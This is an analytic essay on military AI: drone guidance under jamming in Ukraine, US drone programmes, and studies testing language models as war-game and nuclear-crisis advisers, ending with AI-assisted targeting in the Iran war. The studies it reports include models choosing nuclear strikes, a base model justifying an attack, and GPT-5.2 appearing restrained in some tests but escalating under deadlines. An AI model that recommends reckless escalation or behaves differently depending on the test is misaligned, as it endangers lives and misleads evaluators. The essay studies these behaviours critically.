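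Ukraine's TB2s seemed to confirm the lesson in early 2022, when they destroyed Russian vehicles and missile launchers. Russian columns were then advancing quickly, and their air defences were poorly coordinated. Once the front settled, Russia organised its radars, missiles and jammers to cover one another. Ukraine lost many of its TB2s and kept most of the rest away from the front, often using them for reconnaissance. The early successes in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine both came against disorganised air defence, so the second was not independent confirmation of the first.

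American drones had a similar problem. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the X2, a reconnaissance drone made by the US company Skydio. Skydio built it to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were in Iraq and Afghanistan and faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so Russian jammers could easily block its signal. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and built a successor that resists jamming.

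### How terminal guidance works

Ukraine came to rely on much smaller first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video. Jamming is worst for them at the end of the flight. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that its receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose that pilot and jammer transmit at equal power, and that the drone is 5 km from the pilot and 200 metres from the jammer:

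jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (5,000 ÷ 200)² = 625

When the drone was still a kilometre from the jammer, the ratio was only about 25, which a well-designed radio may tolerate. This is why a small jammer beside a tank can protect it. CSIS puts the reach of Russia's portable jammers at roughly 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres.

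Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the flight without its link to the pilot. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch. In a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm then follows the object from frame to frame and another flies the drone towards it, while a neural network keeps refining the object's outline. Another company's module can lock on from a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. VGI-9, a widely used system, also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses larger jammed areas.

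The pilot still decides whether to attack and what to hit. The tracking software follows a shape in the video and does not determine whether a truck is military. The pilot can adjust the aim while the link holds, but nobody can call off the attack if it fails. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, such a drone would not count as an autonomous weapon because a person selects the target, and Anthropic draws a similar line between partly and fully autonomous weapons. Some modules also recognise vehicles and soldiers and suggest them as targets. This task is harder and depends on training images, as Project Maven did, where that dependence caused problems.

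### The claimed hit rates

CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and nobody has published a controlled test of them. CSIS says people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. Their agreement is some evidence for the figures, but some companies sell these systems, and the interviewees may all have heard the same estimate.

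The size of the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS also reports that small, cheap FPV drones succeed on 10–15% of most missions, while highly skilled pilots succeed on 30–50%. A rise from 20% to 70% multiplies hits by 3.5, and a rise from 10% to 80% multiplies them by eight. If skilled pilots also reached 70–80%, their hits would rise by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7, so an army with well-trained pilots should not plan on a gain of 3.5 to eight times.

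CSIS adds that units with guided drones need one or two per target, compared with eight or nine before. This is consistent with the hit rates, because the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate:

at 12%: 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3 drones

at 75%: 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones

The agreement is weak confirmation, however, if the same people worked out one figure from the other.

The success rate also depends on where the counting starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 are lost before their pilots find a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The success rate is 75% per lock but only 45% per launch. A supply officer needs the per-launch figure, though a company would naturally advertise the higher one. The definition of a hit is also loose. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably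 hit a tank but may miss the weak spot that would destroy it.

The 70–80% rates describe an early period of use, so they cannot show how well a drone will do against defences that appeared later. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) was still citing the 2025 figures in August 2026, although the defences had changed. Radio jamming does not stop camera guidance, so defenders have more reason to interfere with what the camera sees. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists inflatable decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. CSIS says that developers must keep retraining target-recognition software as the enemy's disguises improve.

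Other drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and went on recruiting. This doesn't contradict the hit rates, because Ukraine was using more drones of every kind, but it shows that AI guidance had not replaced pilots. Steckler found that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot.

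### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme, which she presented as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. The programme was meant to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to Steckler, it had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

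The Switchblade had also done badly in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to initial tests that had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. One version's poor record does not show that the other versions would also do badly, but it was a reason to test them all against jammers before buying more.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure had slowed it. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. American industry could not produce cheap drones in large numbers, and units received their drones without any new doctrine for using them.

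Replicator provides little evidence about whether thousands of cheap drones would help against China, because that many never arrived. It is better evidence that the United States cannot match Ukraine's output just by setting a target. Ukraine had cheap labour, Chinese parts and the urgency of fighting an invasion. Steckler quotes a manufacturer who said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons are barred from using Chinese components.

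The Pentagon has done better since. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a small American firm, won a $30 million contract to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. This shows how fast a small firm can copy a proven design, although Steckler notes that nobody yet knows how many drones SpektreWorks can make.

### Project Agincourt

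On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a year-long effort to prepare it. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He concluded that a force needs a system built to adapt. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants operators, engineers and companies to work together in short cycles, and commanders near the front to control more of the money.

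This is a more careful conclusion than the ones many people drew from the TB2, because it concerns a way of working rather than a particular machine. Hegseth was less careful in naming the project. He took the name from the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where, he said, the English used a new technology, the longbow, to defeat a larger French army in outdated armour. But English archers had won at Crécy with the same weapon almost 70 years earlier, and at Agincourt deep mud and a narrow field also helped them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the war.

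The evidence also does not yet support the command's name. CSIS found in 2025 that autonomy, as the American military defines it, was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian forces often call any unmanned system "autonomous". In December 2024 they attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. Most of the record comes from piloted drones, so it is good evidence about them but cannot show that drones which choose their own targets would do as well.

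Owen West, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. In a memo of 30 November, they set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. They gave themselves until 31 December 2026 to consult Congress about its powers and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying more value than it spends.

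The command still lacked a settled legal basis. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise it, but National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law, though he may need legislation for the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not act.

In a letter of 19 October they had written that "Evidence will decide outcomes" in choosing equipment, with competitions, exercises and combat determining which systems to expand and which to cut. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes another line, "Urgency does not excuse imprecision." They also counted "our lead in super intelligence" among America's strengths, a much larger claim than the guidance modules in Ukraine can support.

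Evidence is a better guide than a forecast like the one the Pentomic planners relied on, but every result comes from particular conditions. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. That is a strong result for the tasks the judges set, which included ease of use and speed of production. It doesn't show that such drones could cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, because their cables usually run to tens of kilometres at most.

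The Army has also struggled to cut systems that fail. For years its infantry brigades used and valued the Shadow, an unarmed reconnaissance drone. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache attack helicopters, partly because the Shadow was familiar. An earlier pairing of Apaches with drones in Iraq had worked well, and its commander told Steckler that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. But the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Units began deploying without it. The Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, whose own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture in which officers benefited from reporting success.

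### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Jamming is the best argument that Ukraine's lessons apply to a war with China. War on the Rocks argues that the threat to GPS is not confined to Ukraine, and that a shortage of operators and the need to move supplies and casualties would also make autonomy useful in the Indo-Pacific. The physics is the same everywhere, so a weapon that needs a weak radio signal from far away will be vulnerable near any competent enemy's jammer.

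Ukraine also has some experience with drones at sea and at long range. Its remotely piloted boats sank several Russian warships in the Black Sea. In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. The V-BAT then flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian missile battery for Ukrainian rockets to hit. CSIS got this account from the company, and one successful mission is little evidence of reliability, but it does show that a drone can do more on its own than fly the last few hundred metres to a target.

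Distance makes the need for autonomy greater in the Pacific and also makes the task harder. Even over flat water, the curve of the Earth blocks a direct radio link. The range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. For a drone 10 metres above the waves and a ship's antenna at the same height:

4.1 × (√10 + √10) ≈ 26 km

Beyond that, the pilot needs a relay or a satellite, which the enemy will try to jam or destroy. In Ukraine, terminal guidance typically takes over once the drone is within sight of a target that a person has already found. In the Pacific, a drone that lost its link early might have to cross a hundred kilometres of sea and find the target itself, a task that the 70–80% hit rate does not measure.

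Drones also have less to navigate by over open water. Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and terrain data, but the sea has few fixed features to compare. A manager at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds crewless ships, told Steckler that such ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do. He also asked what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake and nobody is aboard to clean it out.

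The targets would also differ. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators described a target more than 1,250 km away and mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. A refinery doesn't move, but a ship doing 20 knots could travel about 257 km in the time a drone took to fly 1,250 km at 180 km/h. A warship can also shoot back, and a small warhead that disables a truck may do little to a large ship. According to CSIS, even the Lyutyi's final approach was mainly manual.

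Rain, fog and darkness weaken cameras in both places, but not equally often or in the same way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in tropical or East Asian conditions, even if its training data included them. Developers try many versions and keep whichever does best in the tests. If all the tests take place in Europe, they will keep changes that help there and may not notice what those changes do elsewhere. The paper does not measure this effect, though the fall in Maven's accuracy in the Philippines makes it plausible. This complicates Hegseth's lesson, because adapting faster to one front means more rounds of this selection.

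Supply may be the largest difference. Ukraine says it uses about 9,000 drones a day, and it can bring in parts overland from its neighbours. Forces on a Pacific island would depend on ships and aircraft that China could attack. China also makes many of the batteries and other parts that drones need. War on the Rocks' *Sailors, Sailors Everywhere and not a Berth to Sleep* (2021) notes that nearly all permanent US bases in the region are either within range of Chinese missiles or too far away to deliver much firepower. The same missiles could hit drones stored at the nearer bases.

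West and Strasiser accept that the theatres differ. In their letter they compared the Pacific with Europe and proposed that each theatre should "build its own mix" of systems, MeriTalk reports. The US Navy set a good precedent in the Second World War. According to Stubbs in *A Four-Ocean Navy*, it organised its Pacific fleet around carriers, submarines and amphibious assault, with a huge floating supply force, and its Atlantic fleet mainly around protecting convoys from submarines. Every additional type of drone needs its own parts and training, but separate mixes are probably still better than sending the same drones everywhere.

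Choosing a separate mix still requires evidence from the Pacific, where there has been no recent war. Most of that evidence will have to come from exercises with long flights over water, moving ships, bad weather, jamming and interrupted supply. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. According to National Law Review, the Army had already ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including long-range weapons, by fiscal year 2028. It gave that order on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech.

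Adaptation may also be harder to transfer than Hegseth suggests. Ukrainian engineers learn quickly because their drones are used against the enemy every day. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, hopes the command will help Western forces overcome the arrogance that led many to dismiss Ukraine as an "eastern European issue". In peacetime, Western forces could copy Ukraine's close ties between soldiers and manufacturers, but they would not have its daily combat results to learn from. Steckler warns that it may be too late to make the changes once a major war begins, because the next fight may not allow the years of adjustment that Ukraine has had.

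## Language models as military advisers, 2023 to early 2026

A drone pilot usually learns within minutes whether the drone hit, whereas an officer who asks a language model for a plan may never learn whether the advice was good, because nobody can see how the rejected plans would have turned out. Armed forces began trying language models within a year of ChatGPT's release. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, cite a press report that in July 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. By February 2026 American forces were using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

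### Why there is no single accuracy figure

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random using those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. It converts scores into probabilities with the same formula that image classifiers use for their confidence figures, except that it first divides every score by a setting called the temperature.

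Suppose a model has written "We recommend" and only two words could plausibly follow, "waiting" with a score of 4.0 and "striking" with 1.8. At a temperature of 1, "striking" has a probability of 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap between the scores and reduces that probability to about 1%. The model then continues from the chosen word, so a single unlikely draw can lead to a page of fluent argument for an attack.

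A summary can be accurate but incomplete. A model might condense a long intelligence report into 20 true sentences but leave out that a clinic has opened in one of the buildings. A tester who checks whether each sentence is true would score the summary at 100%. A tester who looks for five facts the commander needed, and finds four, would score it at 80%. Neither score would show that the missing fact was the most important.

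Advice is even harder to grade. Someone can check the coordinates of a recommended target, but its priority depends on what the commander wants to achieve, and experts disagree about such judgements. For this reason, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, gives no correct answers to its 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It measures which options each model tended to choose and how often it chose the same one again.

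Eight models each answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. The figure ranged from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Google's Gemini. In 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once cannot know whether the model would answer differently another time. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but agreement does not prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also most often chose to use nuclear weapons, in 1.9% of its answers.

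### The first war games

Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of interaction among eight invented countries, all played by one language model. Each day the model wrote private reasoning for each country and then picked from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

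They gave each action a score of 2^*x* − 4, where *x* rises from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack. The six scores are −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. A country's escalation score for the day is the sum over its actions. These were the averages in the scenario with no initial incident:

| Model | Violent actions (non-nuclear) | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
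| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Llama 2 has the lowest score in the table, although it launched about four nuclear attacks in ten runs. GPT-4 committed no violent acts but scored more than twice as high. This is possible because each act of posturing scores 4 points, so 15 of them count as much as one nuclear attack. A government that cared mainly about avoiding nuclear war would rank the two models in the opposite order.

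The last row shows a version of GPT-4 without the later training in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones. It used nuclear weapons far more often than the other models and once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues point out that companies don't normally deploy such models. But the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training greatly affects a model's behaviour, and a buyer cannot tell from the product's name whether a model has had it.

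No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single day. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models absorbed a bias from international relations research, which covers how wars escalate more than how they wind down. They did not test this idea, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

They also had no human players, so their results cannot show whether people in the same position would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison in a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China. Models imitating the players agreed with the real ones on about half of the 21 possible actions. That figure measures agreement with the players, who may themselves have been wrong. On the remaining actions the models differed systematically from the people. The results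 also depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it. For example, the models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether they first wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated the team's decision. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The models also could not reproduce the effect of a player's background, which a staff would need in order to predict how a particular group of Chinese officers would react.

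### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer game with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had chosen the original action.

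There were 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played a side 14 times, 12 against its rivals and two against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to Claude using tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14 cases, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme action worse. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved some concession to the enemy.

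GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The other models also misjudged it this way during play. In one game, Gemini noted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to act on its threats and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

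Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular storylines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot. Ending every game with a winner and a loser may also have encouraged aggression. A real government can often accept a poor settlement and recover later, but a player who is behind on the last turn has nothing left to protect.

News coverage made the result sound more uniform than it was. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, leading models in the London game "all quickly favored launching warheads", but GPT-5.2 used no nuclear weapons in five of its open-ended games.

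### Do the findings hold for the next model?

Claude 2.0 never used a nuclear weapon in 30 runs of the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 used them in most of Payne's games, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Anyone who predicted each result from the one before would have been wrong both times, though the tests changed along with the models. Payne's games started in a crisis between nuclear powers, while the benchmark asked single multiple-choice questions.

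GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves. In the benchmark it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. In Payne's games it crossed that line in 64%. Part of the gap comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other, because a game offers many chances to launch. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the chance were 2% on each turn, and the turns were independent, the chance of at least one launch would be:

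1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

This is still less than half of what Payne observed. The rest could come from the deadlines, from an opponent that kept escalating, or from the aim of winning. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike also raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats or strikes in the benchmark, but only by 4.2 percentage points. The same model can therefore look restrained or reckless depending on the test, and the test may affect the results as much as the model does.

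The multiple-choice format also affects the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers to escalation questions and 39% of answers to the other questions. On arms control, every "None of the above" answer proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options had not allowed.

Findings about countries also differed between studies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier study by Jensen and others in which models were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, models chose nuclear threats or strikes least often for the United States, at about 10%, and most often for North Korea, at 31%. The earlier study's questions covered foreign policy in general, so both results may be right.

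Payne did see strong parallels between the nuclear games and an earlier tournament of a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which Google's model had been ruthless and OpenAI's very cooperative. The most durable finding is probably that answers vary from run to run, because this variation comes from the way these models sample words. Developers and users can reduce the variation, but they would have to measure it again in each new version.

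Elbaum and Panter drew the most reassuring conclusion from this research, that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. They used a small open model, Mistral-7B, to repeat the scenario in Rivera and colleagues' game that has no initial incident. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.4 to 2.8. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut it by 48%.

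They recognised that one model is a narrow basis for their conclusion, but argued that they had picked a hard case. Mistral-7B had little safety training, so they expected it to escalate more quickly than the models in the original study, and they expected better models to be easier to control. But Mistral-7B may not have been such a hard case, because its escalation score before any treatment was 6.4, lower than GPT-4's 9.8 and far lower than GPT-3.5's 20.9 in the same scenario.

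Elbaum and Panter's treated model also launched no nuclear attacks in ten runs. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that launched them in as many as one run in four could still have produced that result by luck. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the invented countries achieved their aims. An adviser that always urges restraint will score well on their scale but may still give bad advice to a country about to be invaded. The experiment shows that instructions matter, which is a good reason to distrust alarming results from a model that nobody has tried to instruct properly.

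### Who follows a machine's advice?

A bad recommendation does less harm if the person reading it rejects it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, and Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the study comparing Patriot and Aegis, tested how readily people change their minds. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

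The participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more under a time limit of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and its suggestion could be right or wrong. These three variables made eight conditions, and a ninth had no suggestion.

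People with the least background in AI were slightly more inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to follow it when it was wrong, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most background. The study compares this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. However, it measured background mostly by how much people had used AI and heard about it. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

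*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether the results apply to soldiers by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested than to whether it was a machine. The paper concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggests that military education may be the reason.

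At least part of the difference may simply be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, rather than better at judging machines. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. Somebody who is usually right has more reason to keep a first answer than somebody who is guessing and loses nothing by accepting a suggestion.

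The cadets' attention to testing is also less reassuring than it looks. The researchers assigned right and wrong suggestions at random, so the adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more reliable than the other. The cadets couldn't have known that, and preferring tested equipment is normally sensible. But an officer who hears that a system has passed extensive tests, without hearing what the tests covered, may rely on it in the same way.

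Officers differ from cadets in experience and responsibility, and a survey participant who picks the wrong aircraft puts no lives at risk. The adviser in the experiment gave only a one-word verdict, whereas a language model also gives reasons, which could make a mistake either easier to spot or more persuasive. The study gives some reason to hope that training helps, but it can't show how targeting officers will treat recommendations when they are tired and have already reviewed hundreds that day.

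### Benchmark scores and fitness for war

Developers usually present a new model with its scores on general tests, such as puzzles or programming problems. Khlaaf and Myers West object that officials and companies treat these scores as evidence that a model is fit for war. Before engineers approve a safety-critical system, they establish that it meets its written requirements and that it does its intended job, in its intended setting, without unacceptable risk. A general test cannot establish either point, because it is not designed around a particular job. Aviation regulators, for instance, certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for its use, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

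Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar criticism of AI "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. They argue that testers cannot know which answers would be harmful unless they know what the model is for. They prefer a traditional safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to decide how to evaluate generative models, for looking at broad capabilities instead.

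Errors can also build up when several models work in sequence. Suppose one model transcribes an intercepted call, a second translates it and a third ranks the speaker as a target, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result, the chain is right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Testing each model separately would not reveal this.

The nuclear benchmark supports Khlaaf and Myers West's main point. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. If behaviour doesn't carry over from one kind of nuclear question to another, a score on programming problems is unlikely to predict how a model will answer either kind. Khlaaf and Myers West go too far, though, in claiming that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data,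 since language models often do well at tasks that nobody trained them for.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) makes the opposing case, warning that extreme scepticism would give an advantage to less scrupulous rivals. It accepts that companies oversell their products, for example by claiming that a language model can immediately replace intelligence analysts, but argues that critics rely on tests of models in unrealistic conditions. As evidence that the fears are exaggerated, it cites its authors' own experiment with Mistral-7B. It predicts still better results from the more advanced models that governments buy. This may turn out to be true, but the authors had not tested those models.

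The Council on Foreign Relations article is right that delaying a useful technology can do harm, as the slow adoption of laser-guided bombs in Vietnam showed. This point is hard to apply to language models because the article gives no example of a mission that failed for lack of one. Its practical advice is also closer to that of Khlaaf and Myers West than its tone suggests. It recommends that the Pentagon build its own staff of independent evaluators and introduce models in stages while measuring how they perform. The main disagreement is that Khlaaf and Myers West want proof of safety for a particular use before deployment, while the article would let the military gather part of the evidence during deployment.

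### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the same kind of evidence became public. Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

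Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary. But he wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He therefore approved of the weapons used in Ukraine without treating their success as evidence for fully autonomous ones. This was reasonable, because a small tracking program, not a language model, guides those drones onto their targets, and their record is almost no evidence of how Claude would perform in charge of a weapon. However, Amodei gave no test results to support his judgement, so readers had only the company's word for how unreliable its models were.

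He also argued that the two exceptions had not, as far as Anthropic knew, held back the military's adoption of Claude. That is evidence about the uses the military had tried so far, so it could not reassure officials who were thinking about a future emergency.

According to a defence official, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked at a meeting in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to the use of Claude in missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports both versions, and nobody has published a record of the meeting.

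The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance. Claude had become part of important operations, and officials objected to a supplier being able to limit them. Michael argued that the government, not a company, should have the final say. That is a serious argument about who should decide, but it does not address whether the software is capable of every lawful use.

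The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to withdraw its objections. Officials threatened to name the company a supply-chain risk and to force it to hand over its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American firm.

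Other developers had accepted more of the Pentagon's terms. Officials said in February that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes in unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. The three companies did not comment. These agreements do not establish that the companies' engineers considered their models ready to control weapons, because unclassified work consists largely of office tasks, and a company may accept broad terms because it expects the customer not to use all that they permit.

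The order and the label settled who would supply the government, at least for a time, but produced no new evidence about reliability. Claude also stayed in service at first, and Central Command used it in the opening strikes on Iran. Replacing Claude would be expensive because so many military systems include it. What staff had learned about its mistakes also might not apply to the replacement.

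## General-purpose models in the Iran war, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that American forces had never before used AI on this scale to select targets. The Pentagon has published little about how the forces used it, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials.

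### From database to strike

*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. It says the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. The Maven Smart System took in surveillance and other intelligence, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helped choose the weapons. People then nominated the targets, legal advisers reviewed them, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approved them. After a strike, AI tools helped evaluate the result.

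Much of the human role in this sequence is unconfirmed for the Iran campaign. The description of legal review and approval comes from a former official explaining normal practice. The Pentagon has not disclosed how long reviewers spent on each target or how many of Maven's suggestions they rejected. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI could reduce tasks that take hours or days to seconds.

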